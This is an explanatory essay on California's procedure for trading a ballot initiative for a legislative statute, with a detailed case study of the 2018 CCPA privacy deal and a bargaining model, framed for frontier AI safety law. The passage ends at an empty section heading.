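# Trading a Ballot Initiative for a Statute: California's 2018 Privacy Deal and the Writing of Frontier AI Safety Law

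## How a California initiative can be exchanged for a law

In June 2018 the California legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) to keep a privacy initiative, a law its sponsors had proposed by petition, off the November ballot. Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill on June 28, the last day the sponsors could withdraw the initiative, and they withdrew it. This guaranteed them a privacy law, but they gave up the chance to pass one they had written themselves, which the legislature would have found much harder to change.

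California law allows such exchanges, and they are fairly common. Ballotpedia's *List of California ballot initiatives that were withdrawn after signature verification* lists 14 measures that sponsors withdrew between 2016 and the end of 2024, after election officials had verified the signatures. In ten of those cases, the legislature had passed a compromise bill. AI policy became a possible subject for such an exchange in late 2025. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* covers filings by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, among others. None of the 14 measures that the California Secretary of State (2026) certified for the November 2026 ballot concerned AI. Whether an exchange could still produce good AI safety law depends a great deal on procedure, especially the few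 rules that determine who has power over whom and until what date.

### Initiative and referendum

Article II of the California Constitution defines the initiative as the voters' power to propose statutes and constitutional amendments and to adopt or reject them. An initiative statute is an ordinary law in its content, but a majority of voters enacts it, without the approval of the legislature or the governor.

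A referendum lets voters reject a statute that the legislature has already passed. Opponents have 90 days from the statute's enactment to submit their signatures. A company that dislikes a substitute statute, meaning a law that legislators pass to get an initiative withdrawn, can try to refer it to the voters. It needs no more signatures than the initiative's sponsors needed. Some statutes are exempt from referendum, including urgency statutes, which require a two-thirds vote in each house.

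### From filing to the vote

The process starts when one or more voters, called the proponents, send the text of a proposed law to the state Attorney General. Under section 9001 of the California Elections Code, they pay a $2,000 fee, which they get back if the measure qualifies within two years. Other people may finance the initiative. In 2018 the California Business Roundtable, a coalition of large companies, sponsored an initiative on local taxes, while the soda industry spent more than $7 million on gathering the signatures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Negotiating and name-calling as California lawmakers head off ballot battles*. Only the proponents can legally withdraw a measure, even when others finance it.

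Most of the present timetable comes from a California statute, *SB 1253* (2014). The Attorney General first posts the text for 30 days of public comment. Proponents may amend it during that period and for five days afterwards, provided the changes stay germane to the original subject. After that the text cannot be changed, so a proponent who discovers a drafting error in the sixth week must either accept it or start again with a new initiative.

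Meanwhile, the state's Department of Finance and its Legislative Analyst have 50 days from filing to estimate the fiscal effects. The Attorney General then has 15 days to write a title and a summary of at most 100 words. Voters can't sign until that is done, so roughly nine weeks can pass between filing and the first signature.

Proponents then have 180 days to collect signatures equal to 5 percent of all votes cast for governor at the last election, or 546,651 for 2026. (A constitutional amendment takes 8 percent, or 874,641.) Once they have a quarter of the required signatures, they must tell the Secretary of State, who sends the measure to both houses of the legislature. Committees must then hold a joint public hearing, which serves as early warning, but they cannot amend the measure.

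County officials first check a random sample of the signatures to estimate how many are valid. If the estimate is below 95 percent of the required number, the measure fails to qualify for the ballot. If it is above 110 percent, or about 601,000 valid signatures in 2026, the measure qualifies. If it falls in between, the counties must check every signature. Sponsors therefore have good reason to collect more signatures than required and to submit them early. For 2026, the Secretary of State recommended submitting signatures by April 17 for a measure that would qualify on the sample, and by January 12 for one that would need the full check.

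To have the full 180 days before April 17, a sponsor had to file by about mid-August 2025. The AI sponsors filed between October and December. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* reports that one of them, Alexander Oldham, filed on December 1 and was cleared to gather signatures on February 5. That left him about ten weeks.

Signatures are also expensive. According to Ballotpedia, the average California initiative campaign of 2024 cost nearly $8.5 million, or $15.08 per required signature. These figures appear to cover only the petition drive, not advertising before the November vote, since 546,651 signatures at $15.08 each come to about $8.2 million.

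The Secretary of State then certifies that the measure has qualified for the ballot. Since July 2011, initiatives could appear only on general election ballots, according to the California Secretary of State's *Statewide Ballot Initiative Guide*. A sponsor who misses one November election ordinarily waits two years for the next.

Few initiatives become law. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, count 2,152 initiatives that proponents submitted for a title since 1911. Of these, 19 percent reached the ballot, and voters passed 35 percent of those, so about one filing in fifteen became law. Once a measure has its signatures, the historical average gives it roughly a one-in-three chance of passing, though an average over a century of very different measures is a weak guide to any single one.

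### Who may change the law afterwards

If voters approve an initiative statute, it becomes harder to change than an ordinary law. Under Article II, section 10(c) of the California Constitution, the legislature can amend or repeal it only by passing another statute that voters also approve, unless the initiative allows changes without their approval.

This rule applies by default, so unless the initiative provides otherwise, even a correction that everybody wants needs a statewide vote. Sponsors can avoid this by including an amendment clause, which sets the vote by which the legislature may make changes. The clause often also requires changes to further the initiative's purposes, a condition that courts can enforce. Sponsors of the two rival chatbot initiatives of 2025 chose different thresholds. The version from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, allowed amendment by a simple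 majority of the legislature with the governor's signature, the same vote an ordinary bill needs. OpenAI's version required two-thirds.

SCOCAblog's legal commentary *How California lives with two legislatures* explains why the default favors the voters. California in effect has two lawmaking bodies, the legislature and the electorate. Without a rule of priority, each could keep undoing the other's work, so section 10(c) gives the electorate the final say.

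An ordinary statute lacks this protection. The legislature passes it by a majority of the members of each house, under Article IV, section 8 of the California Constitution, and a later legislature can rewrite or repeal it by the same majority. A substitute statute is an ordinary statute, even if it exists only because half a million people signed a petition. The voters never approved it, so section 10(c) does not apply.

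California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, is also an ordinary statute, so a majority of both houses can loosen or tighten it with the governor's signature. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. It covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify these companies by the computing power they use and the revenue they earn. As Klaus and colleagues recount, SB 53 began with an expert report and went through the legislature in the usual way. No ballot initiative was involved.

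### The right to withdraw

Before 2014, a sponsor could not withdraw an initiative after submitting the petition. The Secretary of State certified the measure as soon as the counties had confirmed enough signatures, and it went to the voters even if the legislature had since passed everything the sponsor wanted. Sponsors and legislators therefore had to reach a deal before they knew whether the petition had enough valid signatures.

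SB 1253 moved certification to a fixed date, the 131st day before the election, and let proponents withdraw a measure at any time until then. Officials call a measure "eligible" between the verification of its signatures and its certification. In July 2021, for example, the Secretary of State announced that an initiative on plastic waste had enough signatures and set its certification for June 30, 2022. This gave its sponsors almost a year to negotiate while they could still withdraw it.

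Darrell Steinberg, the Senate leader who wrote the bill, said it would allow "reasoned compromise" between the people's representatives and the people's initiatives. Senator Joel Anderson, who voted against it, thought it would restrict Californians' ability to put measures before voters. Both descriptions seem fair. The bill passed the Assembly 55–23 and the Senate 28–9. In the Los Angeles Times, Bob Hertzberg, a senator who worked on several of the 2018 deals, saw it as a return to the "indirect initiative", a procedure involving the legislature that California dropped in 1966.

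The same statute made it a crime for a proponent to seek or accept money or any "thing of value" from a person or company for withdrawing a petition after filing it, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to three years' imprisonment, or both. The law expressly allows a proponent to bargain in good faith for legislation in return for withdrawing.

That leaves a problem of trust, because the legislature may lose interest in the bill if the proponents withdraw first, and the proponents may keep their initiative on the ballot if the legislature passes the bill first. The second outcome nearly happened with the plastics initiative in 2022. The legislature enacted its substitute on the day of the deadline, and one of the three proponents, all of whom had to sign for a withdrawal, at first held back the letter but eventually submitted it. The episode prompted a further reform, which the Assembly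 Committee on Elections' *SB 297* (2023) analysis describes. Since January 2024, a majority of the proponents can withdraw an initiative after the petition is filed. Section 9604 of the California Elections Code also lets them file a contingent withdrawal notice, which takes effect automatically if a named bill becomes law before certification. If the legislature amends the bill after the notice is filed, the notice lapses, and the proponents can file a new one if there is time.

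### Why the bargaining ends in late June

Time is short because of a second rule, which voters added in 2016 through Proposition 54. Legislators often used to "gut and amend" bills, replacing the whole text at the last minute, sometimes with text on another subject. According to a voter guide to *Proposition 54* (2016), this left many members unable to read a bill before voting on it. The constitution now forbids either house to pass a bill until its final form has been online for at least 72 hours. A house can waive this rule only during a state of emergency declared by the governor, and only if the governor states in writing that the emergency requires the waiver and two-thirds of the house agrees.

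The two rules are largely unrelated, but together they create one deadline and another three days before it. The dates below are for the November 2026 election. The certification and withdrawal dates come from the California Secretary of State's *General Election Calendar*, and the date for the bill comes from counting back 72 hours.

| Date | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| April 17, 2026 | Recommended last day for sponsors to hand in signatures, if a random sample would do |
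| June 22, 2026 | Final text of any substitute statute online |
| June 25, 2026 | Both houses pass the bill and the governor signs it; proponents withdraw by 5 p.m.; the Secretary of State certifies whatever is left |
| November 3, 2026 | Vote |

June 25 was also the last day for the legislature to put its own measure on the ballot. A competing measure is its other defence against an initiative, because if two conflicting measures pass at the same election, the one with more votes prevails. Legislators can move this deadline by statute, as they did in 2020, but they cannot change the 131 days or the 72 hours that way because both are in the constitution.

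In 2018 the election fell on November 6, so certification was due on June 28 and the final text on June 25. LegiScan's *CA AB375* (2018) record shows how closely the privacy bill kept to those dates. The bill had been on the Senate's inactive file since the previous September. Senators revived and amended it on June 21, amended it for the last time on June 25, and passed it 36–0 on June 28. The Assembly's rules would have held the bill until June 30, two days too late, so members voted 54–22 to suspend them. They then passed the bill 73–0, so at least 15 of the 22 members who had opposed suspending the rules voted for the bill itself. Brown signed it less than two hours later.

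Legislators could not change the text during those last three days, because any correction would have restarted the 72 hours and run past the deadline. If they found a mistake on June 26, they had to either pass the bill with the mistake or face the initiative in November. A majority could repair the law later in the year, which made a flawed text easier to accept, but it could also weaken the law.

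At least once, the state has removed an initiative from the ballot after the deadline. In June 2020 the proponent of a property tax initiative offered to withdraw it if the legislature acted within the following days. The Secretary of State certified the measure on June 25, as the law required, then took it off the ballot in July after the legislature and governor had met the conditions. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, it was unclear whether the law allowed this. The 2023 reform settled the question for contingent withdrawals. If the bill is not law by the time of certification, the withdrawal notice has no effect and the initiative goes to the voters.

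## The 2018 privacy deal and what each side gave up

Three acquaintances in the San Francisco Bay Area started the initiative that led to the CCPA. Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer, traced his interest to a party where a Google engineer told him people would be "really freaked out" if they knew how much the company knew about them. He developed the idea of a ballot measure with his neighbor Rick Arney, who worked in finance. In 2016 he recruited Mary Stone Ross, a lawyer who had worked for the CIA and then the House Intelligence Committee. None of them had a background in data privacy, according to Packet Storm's *The Fight Over The Fight For Californias Privacy Future*.

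Ross became the full-time, paid president of their committee, Californians for Consumer Privacy, while Mactaggart and Arney took no pay. Jezebel's *How a Woman Disappears From the History Books* describes the three editing many drafts line by line, running focus groups and meeting lobbyists. They also hired a lawyer, and later the technologist Ashkan Soltani, who helped with the technical details of a second draft.

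The initiative's backers had good reason to avoid the legislature. Gizmodo's *California Has 48 Hours to Pass This Privacy Bill or Else* recounts earlier attempts to pass privacy laws. In 2003 legislators passed the "Shine the Light" law, which let Californians ask whether a company had given their data to others for marketing, but companies could avoid the disclosure duty by adding a clause to their privacy policies. A broader bill died in committee in 2013. That year former state senator Steve Peace filed a privacy initiative, then dropped it when the Legislative Analyst projected large costs to the state.

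### Drafting, signatures and money

Ross and Mactaggart filed a first version of the initiative on September 1, 2017, and a second on October 12. The Attorney General cleared the first for signature gathering on November 7 and the second on December 18, according to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative*. The campaign waited for the second version, number 17-0039, and so lost about six weeks of collecting time.

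On May 3, 2018, the sponsors reported submitting 625,000 signatures. They needed 365,880, so the petition could have qualified even if two in five were invalid. This was nine days after the date the Secretary of State had suggested for measures relying on a random sample, and the state did not declare the initiative eligible until June 25. By then, both sides had bargained for weeks and the sponsors had announced a deal with legislators. Nobody seems to have doubted that the initiative would reach the ballot.

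Mactaggart gave $3 million of the $3.05 million the committee raised, and the next largest donor gave $49,000. Ross and her partners tried hard to find more donors but failed. About $1 million went to signature-gathering firms, according to Gizmodo. That is roughly $2.73 per required signature, less than a fifth of the 2024 average.

The California Chamber of Commerce sponsored the opposition group, the Committee to Protect California Jobs, which raised $2.15 million. Google, Facebook, AT&T, Comcast, Verizon and two car-industry associations gave $200,000 each, and Amazon and Microsoft gave $195,000 each. The carmakers and dealers opposed the initiative because they use personal data to find out who is about to buy a car. The committee argued that the initiative would cut California off from the global internet and benefit only trial lawyers, who could sue without proving that anyone had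 been harmed.

The politics changed in March 2018, when the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a quiz app. On April 11, Facebook announced that it would stop funding the opposition.

Even so, Mactaggart did not expect an easy campaign. Political consultants had told him that the opposition might spend up to $100 million, which he could not match. The estimate came from people in the business of running campaigns, and the opposition committee had spent only $1.28 million by the end of June, but Mactaggart believed it. He told Gizmodo he was "terrified" and expected opponents to portray him as a rich man who did not know what he was doing. His own consultant expected "ungodly amounts of money" to be spent on television ads against the measure.

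### The bargaining

Senator Bob Hertzberg later said his objective was to "get the damn thing off the ballot." He worked with Assemblyman Ed Chau, who led the Assembly's privacy committee. Chau's stalled 2017 bill, AB 375, became the vehicle for the deal.

According to participants interviewed by the IAPP (2018), an association of privacy professionals, Hertzberg and Chau took the text of the initiative to the companies and asked each one what it would change, what it could accept, and what would make it walk away. Legislators then sent revised text to Mactaggart, who went through it with his attorney, marked what he would accept, and sent it back. He dealt through legislators because he did not want to negotiate with "a whole bunch of tech companies".

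The companies' objections reached Mactaggart as proposed legislative language, so he could accept or reject a clause without reaching an agreement with Google or AT&T. This account may be too simple, because Capitol Weekly's *Brown signs data privacy bill; ballot fight avoided* (2018) describes a week of tense, closed-door talks between the initiative's backers and the internet companies themselves.

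People also disagree about how long the bargaining lasted. Eric Goldman, a law professor, complained at the time in *A Privacy Bomb Is About to Be Dropped on the California Economy* that the legislature would spend seven days on a major bill, when the European Union had spent four years on its privacy regulation. Hertzberg replied to such criticism that the drafting and emailing had gone on for months. Mactaggart told the Los Angeles Times that talks did not really take off until the last two weeks. These accounts can all be true, because a few people had exchanged drafts since the spring and bargained seriously in June, while everyone else had a week to consider the bill.

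Chris Hoofnagle, a Berkeley law professor who had advised the sponsors, thought the stories of a law written in 72 hours came mostly from Washington lawyers who resented being left out of the negotiations. But Goldman's complaint was partly about that kind of exclusion, since most of the businesses and civil society groups the law would affect had also been left out.

On June 21 the campaign's consultant confirmed to the Associated Press (2018) that Mactaggart would withdraw the initiative if the legislature and governor enacted a comparable law within the week. Neither she nor Hertzberg's office gave any details. Five days later, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 5–0, though its members acknowledged that it would need changes after it became law (Bollag, 2018). Hannah-Beth Jackson, the committee's chair, called it "a Hobson's choice" because, she said, the legislature would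 be helpless to do anything if the initiative passed in November.

Many legislators resented this. During the Assembly's debates on the week's ballot deals, Assemblyman Jim Wood read a definition of extortion and told his colleagues that it described what was happening. Yet no one in either house voted against the bill on the final roll call. Capitol Weekly reported the Assembly's vote that afternoon as 69–0, but the official count on LegiScan is 73–0, probably because members may add their votes after the roll closes.

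Legislative leaders had promised amendments to clean up the bill. Hoofnagle's explanation for the unanimous vote was that members could support the bill and still tell unhappy companies that it needed fixing. On this reading, the gaps in the text helped the bill pass, and the unanimous vote is weak evidence that legislators supported what was in the bill.

### Who had to move first

Neither side of the privacy deal trusted the other enough to act first, and in 2018 state law had no express procedure for making the withdrawal of an initiative conditional.

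Legislators solved this with one sentence near the end of the bill. Section 1798.198(b) of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 375* (2018) made the act operative "only if" initiative 17-0039 "is withdrawn from the ballot" under the Elections Code. The legislature could go first without risk, because its law would have no effect if the sponsors broke their word. The sponsors could read the final law after the governor signed it, then decide whether to withdraw the initiative.

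The clause also meant that the sponsors could not keep the statute and still go to the voters. Once Governor Brown signed the bill on the afternoon of June 28, they could withdraw the initiative and get the statute, or campaign for the initiative with no statute to fall back on. Although they moved last, they could not demand more, because the 72-hour rule had fixed the text three days earlier. The contingent withdrawal notice, available since 2024, produces much the same result by making the withdrawal conditional on the statute.

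The clause protected the sponsors only until they withdrew the initiative. It ensured that they would see the statute signed first, but AB 375 had no matching clause to stop legislators from rewriting the statute the following month.

### Two votes to one

In a heated phone call in late June, the three sponsors decided by majority to take the deal, with Mactaggart and Arney in favor and Ross opposed. But the law then required every proponent to sign a withdrawal, and the California Secretary of State's *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Establish New Consumer Privacy Rights* (2018) lists only two proponents, Mary Ross and Alastair Mactaggart. Arney therefore had no legal say, and Ross could have blocked the withdrawal by refusing to sign.

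Ross, who had lost the vote, could therefore still block the deal. If she had refused to sign, AB 375 would have lapsed under its own terms and the initiative would have gone to the voters, even though the governor and 109 legislators had approved the bill that day.

Ross signed because she had promised to. The three had agreed early on, in the committee's bylaws, that a proponent who was outvoted would sign the letter. They had also agreed to accept a legislative solution if it gave them 90 percent of what they wanted. Probably no one could have enforced the bylaws in the few hours available, so the deal depended on Ross keeping her word.

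Ross seems to have had a veto partly because Mactaggart wanted to avoid publicity. He told Jezebel that she had originally served as official proponent to give the group a few quiet months, because a multimillionaire's name would have attracted attention. Ballotpedia lists both names on both filings, however, so the arrangement cannot have hidden his involvement very well. The 2023 reform that lets a majority of proponents withdraw a measure would not have helped him, since one person out of two is not a majority. The Assembly Committee on Elections noted that the change matters only for measures with three or more proponents, about a tenth of those filed in the preceding decade.

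The partnership ended with the campaign. On Sunday, July 1, Mactaggart thanked Ross by email and told her that her account would close on Friday, but she was locked out by Monday morning.

### The two texts compared

Both the initiative and the statute let Californians find out what personal information a large business held about them and tell it to stop selling that information. Both also required the business to put a "do not sell" link on its website. They differed mostly in who could enforce these rights, how companies could respond to people who used them, and who could change the law later.

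| Term | Initiative 17-0039 | AB 375 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Private right of action | Security breaches and other violations; $1,000 per violation | Certain data breaches only; $100 to $750 per consumer per incident, or actual damages if higher |
| "Sale" | Included sharing data for a third party's commercial purposes | Transfer for money or "other valuable consideration" |
| Access | Categories of data collected, and to whom the business sold it | Categories and specific pieces of data, but only categories of buyers |
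| Deletion | None | Yes, with nine exceptions |
| Minors | No separate rule in the official summary | No sale of data on under-16s without consent |
| Charging more to people who opt out | Prohibited | Allowed within limits |
| Businesses covered | Over $50 million in revenue, or selling data on 100,000 people or devices, or half of revenue from selling data | Over $25 million in revenue, or handling data on 50,000 people, households or devices, or half of revenue from selling data |
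| Other enforcement | Public agencies and whistleblowers | Attorney General, after 30 days to cure |
| Later amendment by the legislature | 70 percent of each house | Simple majority |

The concession on the **private right of action** mattered most to the companies. Mactaggart recalled that nearly every industry representative he met told him, in effect, that they did not mind most of the initiative but hated that provision. Hertzberg agreed, telling Techwire a year later that it "would have been horrible" if the provision had passed.

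Suppose 10,000 people tell a retailer to stop selling their data and the retailer carries on. Under the initiative, each of them could have sued for $1,000, for a total of $10 million. Under AB 375, none of them can sue, because no data has leaked. Only the Attorney General can act, and under section 1798.155 the retailer has not violated the law if it corrects the problem within 30 days of being notified.

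Consumers kept the right to sue over data breaches, but only if the stolen data was unencrypted or unredacted and the business had failed to maintain reasonable security. Anyone seeking the fixed damages must first give the business 30 days to fix the problem, if it can be fixed. The consumer must also notify the Attorney General, who can take over the case or tell the consumer not to proceed. AB 375 sets no test for when the Attorney General may do this.

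For a breach affecting a million Californians, damages under the statute would still run from $100 million to $750 million, compared with $1 billion at the initiative's $1,000 rate. Companies therefore still had good reason to worry about their security, but much less reason to fear consumer lawsuits over the rest of the law.

**The meaning of "sale".** Ross thought the change to the definition of "sale" was nearly as serious. The right to opt out applies only to sales, so a company can avoid it by using data in ways that don't count as a sale. The initiative's definition included sharing data for a third party's commercial purposes. Ross said that AB 375 had "a very traditional definition" and that most of these companies share data rather than sell it.

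She was right about the direction of the change but somewhat overstated it. AB 375 covers renting, disclosing or transferring data for money "or other valuable consideration", which goes well beyond cash sales. A website that gives an advertising firm its visitors' data in return for free services is arguably selling it. But a company can argue the opposite, and an individual consumer cannot sue to have a court decide.

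The statute also requires companies to disclose less about where people's data went. The initiative would have required them to name the buyers. The summary that the legislature's lawyers placed at the top of AB 375 still refers to the "identity" of these third parties, and the IAPP (2018) reported on the day of signing that companies would have to disclose to whom they sell data. But section 1798.115, which has legal force, requires companies to disclose only the categories of third parties. A consumer might learn that a pharmacy had sold her data to "data brokers", but not which ones.

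Under the initiative, a business could not treat customers differently for using their rights. AB 375 has the same rule but makes an exception that lets a business charge more or offer worse service if the difference is "reasonably related" to the value of the data. A business may also pay people for permission to sell their data, provided its methods are not "unjust, unreasonable, coercive, or usurious." The exception makes commercial sense for a free service funded by advertising, but it also means some people will have to pay to use a right that the initiative would have given them free.

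AB 375 covered many more businesses than the initiative would have. It halved the revenue threshold to $25 million and the data threshold to 50,000 people, households or devices. The data threshold also included data that a business buys or receives, while the initiative counted only data that a business sells.

The statute gave individuals more as well. According to the Attorney General's summary, the initiative offered a right to learn the categories of information a business had collected. AB 375 lets people request the specific pieces of information, free of charge, twice a year, and in a format they can take elsewhere. A person can therefore see their actual location history, for example, instead of learning only that a company collects "geolocation data".

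The right to deletion was new. A consumer can require a business to erase information, but only if the business collected it from that consumer, so the right does little against a broker that bought the data elsewhere. Some of the nine exceptions are also loose, such as one that lets a business keep data for internal uses "reasonably aligned" with what the consumer expects.

AB 375 reverses the default for children. A business may not sell the data of anyone it knows to be under 16 without permission, which must come from a parent if the child is under 13 and from the child otherwise. Businesses cannot avoid this rule by deliberately ignoring a customer's age.

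The initiative would have spread enforcement among consumers, whistleblowers and public agencies, but AB 375 relies almost wholly on the Attorney General. The Attorney General must write the regulations, advise any business that asks how to comply, and sue businesses that don't comply, for up to $7,500 per intentional violation.

The sponsors had expected pressure over private lawsuits, and Ross said they had written strong powers for the Attorney General into the initiative as a precaution. They accepted the narrower right to sue on condition that the Attorney General's office would enforce the law strictly and have the money to do it. The funding was the weak part of this arrangement. AB 375 sends a fifth of all penalties to a fund for enforcement costs, the same share as in the initiative, but penalties arrive only after successful cases, and the legislature decides when to release the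 money. A private right of action needs no state funding, which is a large part of its value to people who do not trust the state to enforce a law against powerful companies.

Businesses did not have to comply until January 1, 2020, eighteen months after the governor signed the law. The delay gave them time to prepare, and it gave legislators the rest of the 2018 session and all of 2019 to change the law before it took effect. When reporters asked on June 28 what might change, Chau mentioned the private right of action first, though he made "no promises".

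Some changes were unavoidable because the drafters had made mistakes and nobody could correct the text during the last three days. AB 375 refers to a fund created in section 1798.109 and a revenue threshold in section 1798.106, but it contains neither section. Another provision, read literally, would require companies to publish in their online privacy policies the specific data they hold about a consumer. The rule on price differences is based on the value that data provides "to the consumer", but the drafters almost certainly meant its value to the business.

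Sources disagree about the vote the legislature would have needed to amend the initiative. Hoofnagle told the IAPP it was two-thirds of both houses. Government Technology's *Major California Privacy Legislation and Ballot Measure Race Toward Looming Deadline* put it at 70 percent, which matches the initiative's text.

The 70 percent and two-thirds thresholds are close in practice. They require 56 and 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly, and 28 and 27 in the 40-member Senate. Amending AB 375 takes only a simple majority, which is 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. Government Technology wrote that this lower threshold might be "a huge selling point" for legislators, which seems right.

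Jackson's claim that the legislature would have been helpless was an exaggeration. Both houses had just passed a privacy bill with the votes of far more than 70 percent of their members. Under the initiative, they could still have corrected a bad cross-reference, but they would have struggled to pass an amendment that privacy groups opposed, because 25 Assembly members or 13 senators could have blocked it.

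### Mactaggart's case and Ross's

"I actually prefer it," Mactaggart said of the deal in an interview with the IAPP that summer. He thought legislation was the more appropriate way to regulate a fast-moving field, even though the legislature would never have acted without the initiative. He also did not regret the concession on the private right of action, which he saw as one way to enforce the law. He cared more that under AB 375 "the violation is the harm", so a company could be penalized without anyone having to prove a financial loss.

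He knew that legislators might weaken the law, but "at some point, you just take a risk," he said. He said that privacy advocates would raise an outcry if anyone tried to gut it, and that with Democrats in control he could fight off the worst attempts.

Ross thought the statute did "a lot" for privacy but did not go nearly as far as the initiative. She worried more about what would come next, because the sponsors had lost "the hammer of the initiative" while the companies still had their money and lobbyists. She did not oppose a legislative deal in principle, but she doubted that this one met the 90 percent standard the sponsors had set for themselves. Hertzberg's spokesperson had described it as an agreement "that everybody 70% agrees with".

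The texts of the bill and the initiative support Ross's argument better than Mactaggart's. Mactaggart said AB 375 was not "at all weaker than the initiative", which is hard to defend. The bill gave people more rights on paper but far fewer ways to enforce them. A company that cured a violation in time faced no penalty, which undercuts his point that the violation itself is the harm. Gizmodo also judged the bill "definitely weaker", and Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that welcomed the deal, conceded that the bill might not be as strong as the initiative.

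Businesses that wanted as little regulation as possible preferred AB 375 to the initiative. CalChamber, which had sponsored the opposition to the initiative, complained about the rushed statute in *Closer Look at Privacy Law* (2018) but called the initiative "even worse".

But Mactaggart was choosing between a law he could have that afternoon and a chance of a stronger one in November. Gizmodo reported that polls favored the initiative, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal had made it awkward for technology companies to campaign against privacy. Early polls often favor measures that have yet to face heavy advertising, though, and he believed that up to $100 million of it was coming. If he lost, he would have spent several million dollars more and might have had nothing to show for it. Given the fate of earlier privacy bills in Sacramento, the legislature would probably not have offered him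 the same terms again. A cautious person could have agreed with Ross about nearly everything in the deal and still reasonably taken it.

It is harder to judge how much to discount a law that its opponents can try to amend immediately. Civil liberties groups were already unhappy with the law as passed. At the news conference on June 28, Mactaggart thanked Nicole Ozer of the ACLU of California for helping to craft the bill, but that night she issued a statement saying it "utterly fails" to provide the privacy protections the public deserved. Like the companies, she wanted the legislature to amend it, but in the opposite direction.

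The companies organized faster, and on August 6 more than 30 industry groups wrote to Senator Bill Dodd, a co-author of the bill. Their letter, *Business Community Requests to Be Included in AB 375 Clean-Up Legislation* (2018), thanked the bill's authors for getting the initiative off the ballot, agreed that the legislature was the better place to debate privacy, and asked for changes.

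## Why sponsors, legislators and companies make these bargains

Mactaggart and Ross disagreed about both how strong AB 375 was and how much of it would survive a few years of lobbying. Simple arithmetic shows why durability can decide whether a sponsor should take a deal.

### The sponsor's choice

Suppose a sponsor can score a law's strength with one number, covering both what it requires and how well anyone can enforce it. The sponsor can then compare two values:

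- Initiative: strength × chance of passing × chance of surviving − campaign cost
- Substitute statute: strength × chance of surviving

All figures in this example are illustrative. An initiative has a strength of 100, a 60 percent chance of passing, a 90 percent chance of surviving and a campaign cost of 10, so it is worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.9 − 10, or 44. Legislators offer a statute with a strength of 70. If the sponsor thinks the statute has a 70 percent chance of surviving, it is worth 49, and the sponsor should accept it. At 60 percent, it is worth only 42, and the sponsor should go to the voters.

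The break-even point is just under 63 percent. Two sponsors who agree about every clause in both texts could still make opposite choices if one trusts the next legislature slightly more. Legislatures trim laws more often than they repeal them, so a 70 percent chance of surviving can also mean that the sponsor expects 70 percent of the law's strength to last.

The initiative gets 90 percent rather than 100 because officials can weaken even a law that voters have passed. After Proposition 140 cut the California legislature's staff budget, legislators moved many of the jobs to a new research bureau in the State Library, funded from a budget line the initiative did not mention (Gerber, Lupia and McCubbins 2004).

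The calculation leaves out the cost of gathering signatures because the sponsor has already spent that money by June. It also leaves out attitudes to risk. The initiative has a 46 percent chance of leaving the sponsor with nothing after an expensive campaign, and a cautious sponsor might accept a statute worth well under 44 to avoid that. Mactaggart, who was terrified of the campaign, was probably such a sponsor.

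### What companies and legislators gain

The companies face an expected burden of 54 from the initiative (100 × 0.6 × 0.9), and fighting it would cost them another 20. They should therefore accept any statute with an expected burden of up to 74. The sponsor needs at least 44, so any statute worth between 44 and 74 leaves both sides better off.

This range is 30 wide, the sum of the two campaign budgets. If both sides agree about the odds, settling saves them only the cost of the campaign, and they bargain over how to divide that saving. With a statute worth 49, the companies keep 25 and the sponsor keeps 5.

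The initiative's chance of passing moves the whole range up or down:

| Chance of passing | Least the sponsor should accept | Most the companies should accept | Weakest acceptable statute, at 70% survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 29 | Any |
| 35% | 21.5 | 51.5 | 31 |
| 60% | 44 | 74 | 63 |
| 80% | 62 | 92 | 89 |

The 35 percent row uses the historical average for California initiatives that reach the ballot. A sponsor with those odds can still get a deal, but should settle for a statute about half as strong as a sponsor with a 60 percent chance would need. At 10 percent, the sponsor would lose by going to the ballot, so the threat is a bluff, though the companies might still concede something if they can't tell that it is.

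Disagreement about the initiative's odds can prevent a deal. If the companies think it has only a 20 percent chance, they will accept no more than 38, which is less than the sponsor's 44. But a deal can be easier when the two sides disagree about how much of the statute will survive. If the companies expect their lobbyists to halve its strength, they count its burden as 35, while a sponsor who expects 70 percent of it to last counts its value as 49. Both sides think they have done well, but at least one has misjudged how much will survive, so a sponsor should be suspicious if the companies agree too readily.

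Representing a law's strength as a single number also hides trades between clauses. In 2018, dropping most of the private right of action probably reduced the burden on the companies much more than it reduced the law's value to Mactaggart. That difference may have done more to make a deal possible than the saving on advertising.

De Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser found that spending in favor of an initiative substantially raises its chance of passing and that opposition spending lowers it. The 60 percent chance in the example therefore applies only if both sides spend what they have planned. If the chance would be 85 percent without the companies' campaign, their expected burden would be 76.5. Spending 20 on the campaign is then just worthwhile, because it brings the total, including that spending, down to 74.

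Investors also seem to think initiatives matter to companies. John Matsusaka, who studies direct democracy at the University of Southern California, found that shares of companies that contributed to ballot campaigns did unusually well on election day when initiatives failed and unusually badly when they passed. Business groups fared better with measures that legislatures proposed, which fits the companies' preference for dealing with Sacramento.

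Control is the main gain for legislators, who don't pay for the campaign or bear the burden of the law. Hoofnagle, the privacy sponsors' adviser, told the IAPP that the legislature hates initiatives because they commandeer its power and because fixing them takes such a large majority. Legislators may also want to spare their allies a fight. In 2018 the Los Angeles Times reported relief among people who had dreaded three costly campaigns. According to CalMatters (2026), interest groups use initiatives as leverage in every election cycle, and state leaders often prefer a compromise to risking a vote. In June 2026, for example, Uber and the state's trial lawyers were settling a ballot fight through the legislature.

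Legislators want a statute because they can amend it easily, but for the sponsor this means that the statute may not last.

### The commitment problem

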